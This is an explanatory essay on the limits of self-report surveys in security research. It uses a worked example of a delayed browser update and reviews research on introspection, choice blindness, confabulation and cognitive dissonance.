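# Self-reported surveys as evidence of how people make security decisions

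## What security surveys ask and how an answer can go wrong

Research on security behaviour examines the choices ordinary people make when using computers, such as whether to heed a browser warning, install an update, grant an app a permission or open an attachment. Much of the evidence about these choices is self-report, which means anything people say about their own behaviour, intentions or reasons in a survey or an interview. The main alternative is field data, which are records of what people or their machines did in ordinary use. For example, a browser maker can measure a warning's click-through rate, which is the number of times users dismiss the warning in order to proceed, divided by the number of times it is displayed.

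Field data can be hard to get and contain little about what people were thinking. Self-reports are easy to collect and can cover almost any topic. Whether people report their actions accurately is a separate question from whether they report their reasons accurately, because a person can be right about what they did and wrong about why.

### One late update

Suppose that a woman, call her Ines, sees a prompt on a Monday morning to update her browser. She clicks "Later" and goes on with her email. The prompt comes back every day and she clicks "Later" every day, until on the nineteenth day she lets the update run. A month afterwards she fills in a questionnaire about computer security. Its authors could put any of four questions to her:

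- When the last browser update came out, how long did you take to install it? (past behaviour)
- How quickly do you install updates in general? (habit)
- Imagine that this message appears on your screen. Would you install the update? (intention in an imagined case)
- Why did you wait? (the reason for a decision)

Researchers can settle the question about the last update by subtracting the release date from the installation date recorded on her computer. Redmiles, Zhu and colleagues measured updating speed this way in *Asking for a Friend* (2018), which compared survey answers with logs from home computers. A long enough log could also be used to check her account of her habits. Her answer about the imagined case is harder to check because nothing has happened yet. The best available check is to see what she, or people like her, do when the message really arrives.

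Her answer to "Why did you wait?" is a stated reason, the explanation a person gives for a decision when asked, and it makes a claim about cause. If Ines waited because she was busy, she would have installed the update sooner if she'd had a free morning. No log records what she would have done, and Ines couldn't observe it directly either, because she lived through those nineteen days only once, with the prompt and the schedule she had.

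Real questionnaires mix these questions. In the update study, Redmiles and colleagues showed each respondent one of 11 real update messages, asked how soon they would install the update, and gave them two checklists of reasons, one for installing and one against. They later asked how quickly respondents install updates in general. The checklists began "What would make you want to install this update?", so the reasons people ticked were for a decision they had only imagined. Using such a checklist to explain why real users delay requires two inferences, from the imagined decision to the real one and from the stated reason to the actual cause.

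Sometimes a single survey item blurs the difference between what people intend to do and what they usually do. For *Confident yet Concerned*, Adama, Biddle and colleagues (2026) surveyed 236 computing students in Auckland, using the standard Security Behavior Intentions Scale (SeBIS) among other measures. One SeBIS item reads, "When I'm prompted about a software update, I install it right away." This describes a habit, although the scale is named for intentions. Ines might well agree with it because she means to install updates right away. Researchers have other tools for measuring attitudes and past actions. *The Security Attitude Inventory (SA-13)* (2022) is a questionnaire about attitudes, and it lists a separate scale of recalled security actions alongside SeBIS.

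### Why security is a hard subject to ask about

*Empirical Research Methods in Usable Privacy and Security* (Distler, Fassl and colleagues, 2023) points out that people who use technology are usually trying to get something else done, and that merely mentioning security may get them thinking about it when they otherwise wouldn't. Ines, for example, opened her browser on Monday to read email, and the update prompt appeared in front of her inbox. A questionnaire on updating misrepresents that situation by making the update the whole subject.

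People also often dismiss a warning or a prompt within a second or two. Ines made the same quick decision eighteen times, so it would be odd if she remembered any one of them. Distler and colleagues add that past security behaviour is hard to remember and report accurately in any case, and that participants may change both their answers and their behaviour to fit what seems respectable.

Survey answers may also be wrong because people don't know what their computers are doing. *Out of the Loop* (Wash, Rader and colleagues, 2014) combined interviews, a survey and computer logs for 37 users of Windows 7. It found that 28 of them misunderstood what was happening on their computers, and that more than half could not carry out their own intentions for managing the machines. The study is small and the operating system is old, but it exposes a basic problem. A respondent could answer honestly about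 when she updated and still be wrong, because her computer had done something she didn't know about.

### Four steps and an error at each

*A Summary of Survey Methodology Best Practices for Security and Privacy Researchers* (Redmiles, Acar and colleagues, 2017) describes survey researchers' standard model of how people answer a question. The respondent must understand the question, retrieve the information needed to answer it, judge whether that information is good enough and which option fits it best, and then report an answer, and something can go wrong at every step.

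Respondents can easily misunderstand a question. In one study that the guidelines cite, participants interpreted the word "usually" in 24 different ways. Technical terms are worse, and printing a definition next to the question only partly helps, because respondents often ignore it. In the update study, the researchers discarded respondents who, for example, refused an update because of the restart when the message stated that none was needed, or who cited new features when the message mentioned only security. This left 981 people, fewer than half of the sample. Some of those discarded had surely not read the message, but others may have misunderstood the question through no fault of their own. "What would make you not want to install this update?" is a conditional question, so a person who ticks "I wouldn't want to restart" may be giving a sensible answer about updates in general.

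The usual problem at the retrieval step is forgetting. Ines remembers that she put the update off, but she may not remember whether it was for one week or three.

At the judging step, a respondent may settle for the first answer that seems acceptable, which survey researchers call satisficing. The update study's checklist of reasons for not updating has more than fifteen entries, and the second is "I wouldn't have time". This is true enough of almost anyone that a tired respondent can tick it and move on. In written and online surveys generally, people pick the first option most often, while on the telephone or face to face they tend to pick the last. Shuffling the options for each respondent spreads this error evenly across the options but does not remove it.

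When Ines reports her answer, she may shape it for whoever will read it. Social desirability bias is the tendency to give answers that make one look good. People overstate how often they vote, exercise and wear seatbelts, and understate their drinking. Redmiles and colleagues infer from such cases that the same bias must affect answers about security, and warn that even a survey title like "Improving Computer Security" could lead people to exaggerate how much updates matter to them. When they wrote, they were mostly extrapolating from other fields, with some preliminary evidence on privacy. Measuring the size of the bias requires comparing survey answers with field data.

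### A reason with no record behind it

Now suppose Ines makes none of these mistakes. She reads the question properly, remembers all nineteen days, weighs every option, and does not care what anyone thinks of her. She writes that she was busy and didn't want to restart.

Suppose also that the real cause was the prompt's design. "Later" was a large blue button and "Install" was a line of small grey text. If the styles had been swapped, she would have installed the update on the first day, busy or not. She never noticed that the buttons made any difference, so she has no memory of it. But she knows that she was busy and that busy people put things off, so that explanation comes to mind easily and probably feels just like remembering.

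Rationalisation is giving a reason, after a decision, that justifies the decision but did not cause it. Confabulation is sincerely giving a false account of one's own mind or past. Ines's answer is both. If she had known about the button and written "busy" to save face, her answer would have been a rationalisation but not a confabulation. Someone who misremembers installing an update on the day it came out is confabulating but not rationalising, because they are not giving a reason for a decision.

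What Ines lacks is introspective access: first-person knowledge of a mental process that an observer of the same behaviour would not have. A colleague at the next desk, who saw her click "Later" every morning and knew how busy she was, could have filled in that part of the questionnaire for her and given the same answer. This does not mean that constructed reasons are always false. On another occasion being busy might really be the cause, and then Ines's guess would be right. It would still be a guess, and a researcher should give it the weight of a guess. (Psychologists have run experiments in which people do seem to construct reasons like this. How often it happens outside such experiments is in dispute.)

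The four-step model has no obvious place for this error because it assumes that there is something to retrieve. Respondents should catch the error at the judging step, when they consider whether they know enough to answer, but a plausible explanation passes that check.

The standard remedies mostly don't address this problem either. Plain words and a pilot test help Ines understand the question. Asking her on the nineteenth day instead of a month later gives her less time to forget, but that doesn't help if she never noticed the cause. For social desirability, the survey guidelines recommend "forgiving wording", and their example is a question that opens by saying that people have many different reasons for updating their phones or not. This may well make respondents less ashamed to answer, but it also implies that they have a reason and should be able to name it.

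The list experiment is the strongest form of anonymity. Researchers randomly split respondents into two groups and give one group a list of harmless statements. The other group gets the same list plus a sensitive statement, such as "I put off my last update for more than two weeks". Respondents report only how many statements are true of them, not which ones, so they have little reason to lie. If the averages are 1.9 and 2.3 (made-up numbers), the difference of 0.4 means that an estimated 40 percent put the update off. But suppose the added statement is "I waited because of how the buttons looked". Someone who was influenced by the buttons without noticing will honestly leave that statement out of her count. The experiment will therefore produce a good estimate of how many people believe the buttons influenced them, which may differ from how many the buttons did influence.

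The Auckland survey shows the limits of good practice. Five experts checked the questions, 20 people piloted them, the answers were anonymous, and the students read repeatedly that there were no right or wrong answers. In the part on how they decide whether to share data with a website, they also read that "Not sure" was fine. That reassurance helps only people who feel unsure, and Ines doesn't. Adama and colleagues list limited self-awareness, social desirability and overconfidence among the reasons why answers may not match behaviour, and they propose follow-up interviews as a check. An interviewer could clear up a misreading or jog a memory, but if asked about causes, Ines would have to say more about something she has no knowledge of.

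A larger sample will not remove this error either. Random errors tend to cancel out across many respondents, but people who share a culture also share theories about why anyone delays an update, so their guesses tend to agree. Reliability, meaning how consistently a measure gives the same result for the same person, does not prevent the error either, since Ines will give the same explanation next month, that she was busy, even if it is wrong.

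Researchers cannot easily tell whether respondents misjudged which features of a message drive their real decisions or did not read the message carefully. When answers about the details of update messages did not match the logs, Redmiles and colleagues left both explanations open.

### How much of the field relies on self-report

*Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026), a guide for researchers, recommends surveys for things that nobody can observe directly, such as an employee's intention to comply with a policy or how severe a threat seems to them. Problems arise when researchers use survey answers in place of a record of behaviour.

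*Human Vulnerability Assessment in Cybersecurity* (Papatsaroucha, Psaroudaki and colleagues, 2026) systematically reviews 54 studies that propose ways of assessing how vulnerable people are to attack or error. Eleven of these present questionnaires, scales or similar instruments. Seven of the eleven are purely self-report surveys, three combine a survey with another method, and one turns an existing questionnaire into a game with simulated scenarios. One of the three that combine methods uses interviews, which are also self-report, so eight of the eleven rely on self-report alone. The reviewers conclude that the survey instruments assess "reported vulnerability rather than actual vulnerability", and that they may do worst on decisions people make under pressure or distraction.

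The review also covers approaches other than instruments, including monitoring systems and statistical models, and these vary more in method. Of all the approaches reviewed, only ten use self-report surveys alone, and such surveys have become less common in recent years.

The review counts the tools researchers have proposed, not the methods they routinely use. *A systematic literature review of how cybersecurity-related behavior has been assessed* (Kannelønning and Katsikas, 2023) found that 22 of 24 articles on whether employees follow security rules relied mainly on self-assessments, and 17 used only a questionnaire. Two collected objective data. One of these classified facial expressions, and the other used a questionnaire and a simulated phishing campaign to compare employees' intention to comply with their actual compliance. Usable-security research, which studies how ordinary people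 cope with security tools, relies less on self-reports. Distler and colleagues found that 12 percent of papers at five leading venues used only surveys and 13 percent used only interviews.

Most of this effort goes into measuring what people know, feel, intend and habitually do. One of the eleven instruments covers motivation to comply with security policies in general. Papatsaroucha and colleagues don't describe any of them as asking why someone made a particular decision, so a researcher who wants to know why Ines waited will probably have to write a new question.

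## The case that people do not know why they chose

Suppose a researcher does ask Ines why she waited. The best-known argument for distrusting her answer comes from *Telling More Than We Can Know*, in which the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson (1977) proposed that people may have "little or no direct introspective access to higher order cognitive processes". By these they meant the processes behind judging, choosing, solving problems and starting to act.

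Psychologists already accepted something like this about memory. A man asked for his mother's maiden name recalls it at once, but if asked how he found it, he can only say that it came to him. He is aware of the result of the search but not the process. By the 1970s several writers had extended the point from memory to thinking in general, but Nisbett and Wilson noted that none of them had cited data on choices or judgments. The extension also faces an obvious difficulty, because the same man can talk for ten minutes about why he took his job. If he can't observe how he decided, where does his explanation come from?

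Nisbett and Wilson argued that when a man is asked why he took a job, he infers the reason from his theories about what makes people take jobs. He picks a cause that seems plausible in his own case and reports it. He may well be right, but only by the kind of inference a well-informed stranger could also make.

They accepted that people know a great deal about themselves. Ines knows what she was paying attention to on Monday, how she felt about the prompt, and whether she planned to update on Friday, and her colleague may know none of this. But on their account, she can't observe which of these things, or what else, made her click "Later". Nisbett (2006) was blunter in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, a short essay that reuses the old title, and called people "very unreliable informants about why they behaved as they did".

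### Stockings, detergents and two cords

In their most famous experiment, the researchers laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a shop and, under cover of a consumer survey, asked 52 passers-by which pair was of the best quality. People chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. Nobody mentioned position when asked for their reasons. When the interviewers asked directly whether position might have had an effect, virtually everyone said no, usually with "a worried glance at the interviewer".

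Nisbett and Wilson found the effect of position by accident, after trying and failing to influence people's choices with smells. They didn't know why position mattered, but guessed that shoppers habitually hold off on choosing the first things they see. The argument holds whatever the reason, because position affected people's choices and they left it out when explaining those choices seconds later.

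It is less clear how many of the 52 were wrong to leave position out of their reasons. About 13 of them would have picked the right-most pair even if position had made no difference, and the experiment doesn't show which people were swayed by it. Nisbett and Wilson conceded that some may also have suspected the truth and denied it to avoid looking foolish. But the pairs were identical, so anyone who gave one pair's superior quality as a reason was wrong about the stockings.

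In another experiment, 81 male psychology students memorised a list of word pairs. Some pairs were meant to make a particular answer more likely in a later task. For example, "ocean-moon" was supposed to make students say "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. Each of the eight cues raised the share of students who gave the target answer, on average from 10 to 20 percent. The researchers then asked the students why they had given each answer. Nearly all of them could still recall nearly all the word pairs, but they almost never mentioned one as a reason. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it, or that they liked the box.

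These answers are incomplete but may not be false. If the cue doubled the number of students who said "Tide", about half of those who said it would have said it anyway, and even the others needed to have heard of Tide. A student who answers "it's the best-known detergent" is probably naming one real cause and omitting another. Nisbett and Wilson also admitted that their stimuli may often have been necessary for a response without being sufficient, and that people may have been right that something else mattered more. Similarly, Ines's busy month and the look of the buttons might both have delayed her update.

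The third experiment dates from 1931, when the psychologist Norman Maier hung two cords from a ceiling and asked people to tie the ends together. The cords were too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other. There were several easy solutions, such as lengthening one cord with an extension cord, and after each one Maier asked for another. The hard solution was to tie a weight to one cord and swing it like a pendulum. Most people couldn't think of it. When someone had been stuck for several minutes, Maier would casually set one of the cords in motion as he wandered around the room, and the person typically found the solution within 45 seconds.

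Maier immediately asked people how they had come up with the idea. "It just dawned on me," people told him. A psychology professor described picturing monkeys swinging from trees. After persistent questioning, slightly less than a third said that the moving cord had helped.

That third might seem to have had some insight into their own thinking, but Maier had also tested a decoy. He had established that twirling a weight on a cord was no help to anyone. Some people saw him do this before they saw the useful hint, and every one of them credited the decoy and denied that the useful hint had played any part. A weight on a cord does look like a more likely source for the idea of tying a weight to a cord. So the people who correctly named the moving cord may also have been choosing the most plausible cause in sight, with no better candidate to mislead them. (This is one puzzle, and a spatial one.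 Nisbett and Wilson allowed that spatial reasoning might be especially hard to put into words.)

### The awareness ratio

When the researchers asked specifically, about a third of the students in the detergent experiment said the word pairs had probably affected their answers. To find out whether these students had detected a real influence, Nisbett and Wilson calculated an "awareness ratio" for each target word, which is the number of people who report that the cue influenced them divided by the number it did influence.

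Nobody can directly count the students the cue influenced, because nobody knows which students would have said "Tide" without it. Nisbett and Wilson estimated the number by taking the number of cued students who gave the target answer and subtracting the number of uncued students who gave it. As an invented example, suppose each group has 40 students. If 12 students in the group that learned "ocean-moon" say "Tide" and 5 in the other group do, the cue influenced an estimated 7. If 3 students report an influence, the ratio of reported to estimated influence is 3/7, or 43 percent. Suppose the counts for another word are 20 and 12, for an estimate of 8, and 16 students report an influence. The ratio is then 200 percent, and at least half of those reports must be wrong if the estimate is right.

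If students could tell when a cue had affected them, the number who reported an influence should have been close to 100 percent of the number who had probably been influenced. Across the eight words, it ranged from 0 to 244 percent. For some words, the cue had worked but no student reported its influence.

A ratio of 100 percent wouldn't have proved self-knowledge either, because the students who reported an influence might not have been the ones who were influenced, even if their number was right. The ratios are also very noisy. An average effect of ten percentage points among 81 students amounts to eight people at most. In the first invented example, if two more students in the uncued group had said "Tide", the estimate would have fallen from 7 to 5 and the ratio would have risen from 43 to 60 percent, with no change in anyone's self-knowledge. Some of the spread from 0 to 244 percent must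 be chance. The students' unprompted explanations are better evidence, since they almost never mentioned the word pairs.

### Causes that did nothing

People also named influences that had no effect. Nisbett and Wilson asked 152 students to read a passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunk mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some students read a version without the description of the baby's messy crib. Leaving out the description made no detectable difference to how moving students found the passage, but 86 percent of those who had read it said it had increased the passage's impact.

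Another 90 students watched a documentary, some while a power saw ran in the hall outside and others with the projector out of focus. Neither distraction lowered their ratings of the film, but 55 percent of those who heard the saw said it had lowered at least one of their ratings. Only 27 percent of the out-of-focus group blamed the focus, and Nisbett and Wilson described that group's reports as the only reasonably accurate set they had obtained.

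"Telling More Than We Can Know" describes a study in which people watched a film while a power saw ran outside the room. Many said the noise had lowered their ratings of the film, although it had no detectable effect. People could make the same mistake with a checklist of reasons for not installing updates. They could tick "I wouldn't have time" because it sounds plausible, even if lack of time didn't affect their decision.

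These experiments can't show how often people are wrong, because Nisbett and Wilson picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong. They said so, and added that they had been "highly unsuccessful" at it. Most of the things they expected to influence people had no effect, and many they expected to be irrelevant mattered. Overall, their predictions were no more accurate than their subjects' reports. This makes it harder to accuse them of rigging the results. It also fits their thesis, since psychologists with theories about what influences people did no better than students with theories of their own.

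They also limited their claim to ordinary questions asked seconds or minutes after a decision. They allowed that someone might report her thinking accurately if a researcher had coached her to observe it and then interrupted her mid-decision. Ines's questionnaire arrived a month after her decision, and they expected longer delays to make answers less accurate, because people forget what was in front of them and fall back on stock explanations.

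### Comparing people with onlookers

If people explain their own choices by judging what is plausible, then onlookers who make the same judgment should give the same explanations. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this by giving women a long file on an applicant for a job as a counsellor at a crisis centre. They varied five details: whether the file said she was attractive, had an excellent academic record, had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk or had been in a serious car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet her. The readers rated how likeable, sympathetic, intelligent and flexible she seemed, and then said how much each detail had influenced each rating. The researchers calculated the true influence by comparing the ratings of readers who had a given detail with those of readers who did not.

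The researchers asked other women, who never saw a file, questions such as how knowing that someone was physically attractive would affect their liking for her.

The readers were very accurate about intelligence, where their reports correlated .94 with the true effects (1 would be perfect agreement and 0 would be none). They were inaccurate on the other three ratings, with correlations of -.31 for liking, .14 for sympathy and .11 for flexibility. The onlookers did just as well on intelligence (.98) and about as badly on the rest. The readers' reports also agreed closely with the onlookers' guesses, with correlations between .77 and .99. Each of these figures seems to rest on only five averages, one per detail, so the decimals don't mean much. Averages could also hide a few readers who did know their own peculiarities. But it is hard to see why the two sets of answers would match so well if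 the readers were using knowledge that the onlookers lacked.

Nisbett and Wilson concluded that psychologists had been using the wrong test of awareness. They argued that a correct report is evidence of introspective access only if it is more accurate than the guess of an onlooker who has a general description of the situation. By this standard, a survey of why people delay updates would need a second group to guess why other people delay them. If the two groups gave the same answers, the researcher would have learned what people believe about delaying updates, which is useful but doesn't establish why the first group delays them.

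The theory also implies that people's stated reasons should be accurate when the real cause is noticeable, seems like something that would have that effect, and has few other plausible causes competing with it. If the prompt had appeared while Ines was giving a presentation to clients, she would have clicked "Later" and could have said why. Stated reasons should be inaccurate when the cause is something like the order or position of the options, which hardly anyone thinks of as a reason for choosing. The size and colour of a button seem to be the same sort of cause.

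### Swapping the photograph

In the stocking experiment, the evidence against any one shopper is weak because the effect appears only in the group. A team at Lund University in Sweden found a way to examine individuals. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, asked 120 people to look at pairs of photographs of women's faces and choose the more attractive one. Each person saw 15 pairs. On three of them the experimenter used a card trick:

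1. He held up two photographs, with a second card showing the opposite face concealed behind them. The participant pointed to the face she preferred.
2. He laid the photographs face down and slid one across the table. It was the hidden card, with the face she had rejected. His sleeve covered the photograph that she had really chosen.
3. She picked up the card, about two seconds after she had last seen a face, and he asked her why she had chosen it.

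The researchers excluded two participants who saw through a clumsy performance of the trick, which left 118 people and 354 swaps. Participants showed some sign of noticing 46 of the swaps, or 13 percent. Afterwards an interviewer asked increasingly pointed questions, told participants about the swaps, and let anyone who then claimed to have noticed something pick out the faces involved. All kinds of detection together came to no more than 26 percent. People noticed more often when they could look at the faces for as long as they liked, but the similarity of the faces made no difference.

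Johansson and colleagues used the term "choice blindness" for accepting, and giving reasons for, an option one did not choose. Before telling participants that their choices had been swapped, they described such an experiment to those who had reported no swaps and asked whether they would have noticed. Eighty-four percent said yes.

Some of the reasons people gave were plainly invented, because they praised a feature that only the swapped-in face had, such as dark hair when the participant had chosen a blonde. Others clearly came from the original choice. For example, one man holding a picture of a solemn woman said he had chosen her because she smiled. Most reasons were too general to assign to either face.

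The researchers also compared the reasons people gave for swapped choices with the reasons they gave for choices they had really made. Raters who didn't know which were which found no difference in the reasons' emotion, detail or confidence. Both kinds were about equally long, contained about as much laughter, and were equally likely to amount to "I don't know". People questioned their own motives more often after a swap, but in only 5 percent of cases.

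In *How something can be said about telling more than we can know*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) recorded 80 new participants and compared 228 reasons for real choices with 163 for swapped ones. They used more than thirty measures, including pauses, hedges like "I think", word length and verb tense. Reasons for real choices contained slightly more nouns and more positive adjectives, but only among participants whom the experimenter had encouraged to talk for up to a minute. Neither difference appeared in the 2005 recordings, and with so many comparisons one would expect a couple of differences by chance. The same kind of word count did find more than twenty differences between men's and women's answers, so the method was able to detect differences.

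The similarity shows that a reason's fluency, detail and confidence are no evidence that it is true, because people give equally fluent and confident reasons for things they didn't choose. The word counts don't establish the radical reading, which the Lund team raised without endorsing, that people make up their reasons for real choices as well. "She has nice eyes" could be an accurate memory on one trial and an invention on the next, and the transcripts would be identical.

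The photograph swap also does not establish Nisbett and Wilson's thesis that people do not know why they chose. Someone who accepts the wrong photograph is mistaken about *what* she chose, and her false reason follows from that mistake. She may still have known why she preferred the original photograph when she pointed to it.

How often people notice a change depends a good deal on the task. *How something can be said about telling more than we can know* describes the Lund team's supermarket test, in which shoppers tasted two jams or smelled two teas, chose one, and were then handed the other as if they had chosen it. They noticed no more than a third of the swaps, and fewer than half even when the jams were cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit. In *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness*, 60 people detected 34 percent of swaps between neutral faces but only 18 percent between sad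 ones. In *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, researchers altered ratings that 88 people had given, and the participants detected 40.5 percent of the changes.

### Noticing and saying nothing

In all these figures, participants who said nothing are counted as not having noticed the switch. James Moore and Patrick Haggard, neuroscientists at University College London, questioned this in a commentary published alongside the Lund team's 2006 paper. A participant might suspect she was holding the wrong photograph but not want to tell the experimenter.

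In their reply, Johansson and colleagues pointed out that they had by then tested nearly 500 people, many of whom were astonished to learn about the swaps. They also cited the 84 percent who had said they would notice such a swap, and thought it would be odd for people to say this if they had noticed and were hiding it. The astonishment is a fair point, but the 84 percent is weaker evidence, because a person who had noticed might give the same answer to avoid an argument.

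Other researchers soon found a hint that people who don't mention a swap may still have noticed it. In *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, 87 adolescents reported noticing about 10 percent of swaps at the time, but between 55 and 58 percent when the researchers asked afterwards.

*Restoring sight in choice blindness*, published in December 2025 by Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues in Tübingen, reports two experiments designed around this gap. The team moved the task to a computer, which removed the sleight of hand. Of the 64 participants, 41 chose between colour photographs and 23 between black-and-white faces. Each participant chose between two pictures 30 times. On eight trials, the screen then showed them the picture they had rejected for five seconds before they explained their choice. Meanwhile, an eye-tracker measured their pupils, which widen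 when people are surprised. At the end, the researchers revealed the manipulation and asked participants to mark the swapped pairs on a sheet showing all 30.

| | Colour photographs | Faces |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 41 | 23 |
| Swapped trials | 328 | 184 |
| Reported at the time | 185 (56%) | 110 (60%) |
| Not reported, but identified afterwards | 115 of 138 (83%) | 20 of 68 (29%) |
| Pupils on swaps neither reported nor identified | No significant widening | Significant widening |

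(The counts leave out a few ambiguous trials.)

With the photographs, people noticed most of the swaps they seemed to miss but didn't mention them. Only 10 of the 41 people spoke up at the first swap, before anyone had reason to be suspicious, but 31 later identified it. On average, they wrongly marked fewer than one pair each, so they weren't marking pairs at random. Before the researchers had told them anything, 30 of the 41 mentioned the switched pictures when asked whether they had noticed anything special about the experiment.

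Ten people did not mention any swap during the experiment. Nine of them later said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment. Eight said they had come up with reasons for the picture on the screen.

The results are much less clear for faces, which the original experiment used. Participants later identified only 29 percent of the swaps they had not reported. But the memory test was a poor one here, because they also identified only 53 percent of the swaps they had reported aloud. If silently noticed swaps were as easy to remember as reported ones, people had noticed roughly half of the unreported swaps and missed the rest. This rough estimate also allows for wrong guesses, which people made on about 9 percent of the unswapped pairs.

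### What the pupils add

In both experiments, participants' pupils were wider after a swap than after an ordinary trial, even when they didn't mention the swap at the time. From pupil size alone, Grassi and colleagues could tell swapped trials from unswapped ones 66 percent of the time with photographs and 61 percent with faces, but they could not tell reported swaps from unreported ones. This is what one would expect if the participants who said nothing were as surprised as the others, although failing to find a difference is weak evidence that there is none.

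The most important trials are those in which the person neither spoke up nor identified the swap later, because these are the best candidates for real blindness. The photographs produced only 16 usable trials of this kind, from 11 people. The average widening was 0.25 on a standardised scale (95 percent confidence interval -0.11 to 0.61), compared with 0.65 for reported swaps. The data are therefore consistent with no reaction, but also with one nearly as large as the reaction to reported swaps. With the faces, the widening on such trials was 0.53 and statistically significant.

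Those participants may have noticed the swap and forgotten it by the end, or their eyes may have reacted without their ever becoming aware of it. Pupils also widen with mental effort, and when Philip Pärnamets and colleagues found the same widening on unreported swaps in 2023, they took it as a sign of effort in people who were unaware of the swap. Grassi and colleagues think this unlikely because so many of their own participants remembered the swaps. That is a good argument for the photographs, but participants failed to identify most of the unreported face swaps, so the pupil data can't show whether they had noticed those at the time.

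Some of the other evidence is self-report, with the usual problems. People ticked "I thought it was part of the experiment" on a checklist after the event, and Nisbett and Wilson would presumably trust that no more than any other stated reason. After the debriefing, everyone who answered the question in either experiment claimed to have noticed the swaps, but in the experiment with faces, only 11 of 20 had mentioned them beforehand. Some of these claims are probably due to social desirability bias, since few people like to admit that they missed something so obvious. Grassi and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness in the memory test. Once people know that there were swaps, they can look at a pair and work out which picture they must have preferred.

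It's also uncertain how far the result applies to the card trick. A person at a computer can suppose that she pressed the wrong key. A person who points at one photograph and then finds herself holding another has to doubt either her memory or the physical world, and Grassi and colleagues suggest that a good trick may lead her to doubt her memory. They expect people in both settings to notice the mismatch without reporting it, for different reasons, but they have tested this only at a computer.

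The Lund group still held its view when these results appeared. In *The neurocognitive basis of confabulatory introspection*, a doctoral thesis that Johansson, Hall and Pärnamets supervised, Vogel (2024) concludes that people introspect with the same interpretive machinery they use to understand other people's behaviour. The group's Choice Blindness Lab also describes projects of its own that use eye movements, pupil dilation and mouse movements to study what happens when people accept a swap.

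### If people notice and stay silent

If Grassi and colleagues are right about most cases, many of the reasons people give in choice blindness experiments aren't confabulations, because confabulation has to be sincere. The participant would know that she picked the other picture, but go along with the experimenter's false premise out of politeness or because she assumes it's part of the task. Nisbett and Wilson's thesis would lose its most vivid illustration. Their own experiments would be mostly unaffected, since the experimenters didn't swap the stockings people chose, and a student who says he named Tide because his mother buys it has no obvious motive for hiding the influence of a list of word pairs.

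Survey researchers shouldn't find this reassuring. Suppose an interviewer tells Ines that the log shows she postponed another update in March, and asks her why. Perhaps the computer postponed it by itself. If Ines doesn't notice the mismatch, she will sincerely explain a decision she never made. If she does notice, she may trust the log over her memory and say that March was a busy month. The interviewer would write down the same answer in either case.

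## Why people supply reasons afterwards

Owen, an accountant, follows a link to a supplier's invoice page. His browser warns that it can't verify the site's certificate, the digital credential a website uses to prove its identity. He clicks through the warning and reads his invoice. When a researcher later asks why he went ahead, he says, "I knew the site."

This could be the plain truth. If the same warning on an unfamiliar site would have stopped him, then knowing the site made the difference. But there are other ways he could come to say it, or something like it:

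- He had never seen the site before and knows that, but he doesn't want to look careless. He is lying.
- He had never seen the site before, but when the researcher asks whether he had, he sincerely remembers using it last spring. He is confabulating about his past.
- He has used the site for years, but he clicks through every warning he sees and would have clicked through this one on any site. "I knew the site" is then true of the site and false as an explanation of the click. If he believes the explanation, he is rationalising and confabulating. If he is covering up a habit he knows he has, he is rationalising and lying.

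In the last case, a researcher who checked Owen's browsing history would find years of visits and might well conclude that his explanation was correct.

"I knew the site" is also a weaker reason than it sounds. The browser can't verify whether it has reached the site Owen knows or an impostor, and his knowing the real site doesn't show which one it is.

People who don't know why they acted could just say so. Psychologists have several theories about why they so often produce a reason instead.

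### A dollar for a lie

The best-known theory is cognitive dissonance. Festinger and Carlsmith (1959), in *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance*, considered someone who believes one thing and has publicly said the opposite. The conflict puts pressure on him to change one of the two. Since he can't take back what he said, he can change his belief to match it.

In cognitive dissonance theory, the size of the dissonance depends on D/(D + C), where D is the sum of the thoughts that clash with what a person said and C is the sum of the thoughts that fit it, such as having been well paid to say it. As an invented example, if D is 1 and a small payment makes C equal to 1, the ratio is 1/2, but if a large payment makes C equal to 4, the ratio is 1/5. People who were paid less should therefore change their minds more.

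To test this, Festinger and Carlsmith had 71 male students at Stanford spend half an hour putting spools on a tray and taking them off again, and another half hour turning 48 pegs a quarter turn at a time. The experimenter then pretended that his assistant hadn't turned up, and offered some of the students either $1 or $20 to tell the next participant, who was really working for the experimenters, that the tasks were fun. A control group told nobody anything. An interviewer who didn't know which group a student was in then asked him to rate how enjoyable the tasks had been, from -5 to +5.

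The control group's average was -0.45 and the $20 group's was -0.05. The $1 group's was +1.35, which was significantly higher than either.

Each average comes from only 20 students, because the researchers excluded 11 of the 71. Seven of the 11 were in the $1 group, including two who told the woman that the experiment was really boring and one who demanded her phone number so he could explain things later. These three seem to have resisted the lie, and excluding them may have raised their group's average.

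Nobody asked the students why they had lied. The experiment is about beliefs shifting to fit an action, which is one way a person might come to report a false reason. If Owen thinks of himself as careful, his click makes him uncomfortable, and he can relieve the discomfort by deciding that the site was safe. The theory also implies that he should be most convinced of this if he had hardly any reason to click. If his boss had been shouting for the invoice, that would have justified the click, and Owen would have had no need to change his mind about the site.

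### Watching oneself act

Daryl Bem explained such results without assuming any inner conflict. He proposed that people infer their own attitudes from their behaviour, much as they infer other people's. *Rationalization is rational* (Cushman, 2020) traces this theory of self-perception to a 1967 paper. An onlooker who saw a student praise the peg-turning for $1 would suppose that he had enjoyed it, while one who saw him praise it for $20 would attribute the praise to the money. In Bem's theory, the student draws the same conclusions about himself. The theory is closely related to Nisbett and Wilson's claim that people explain their choices as a well-informed stranger would.

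The two theories seem to disagree about what happens if an experimenter first reminds people of their original attitude. Dissonance theorists would expect the attitude to change more, because the reminder makes the conflict more obvious, while self-perception theorists would expect it to change less, because people infer their attitude from their behaviour only when they have little inner evidence of it. Greenwald (1975) set out both predictions but argued that the theories are too flexible for such tests to decide between them.

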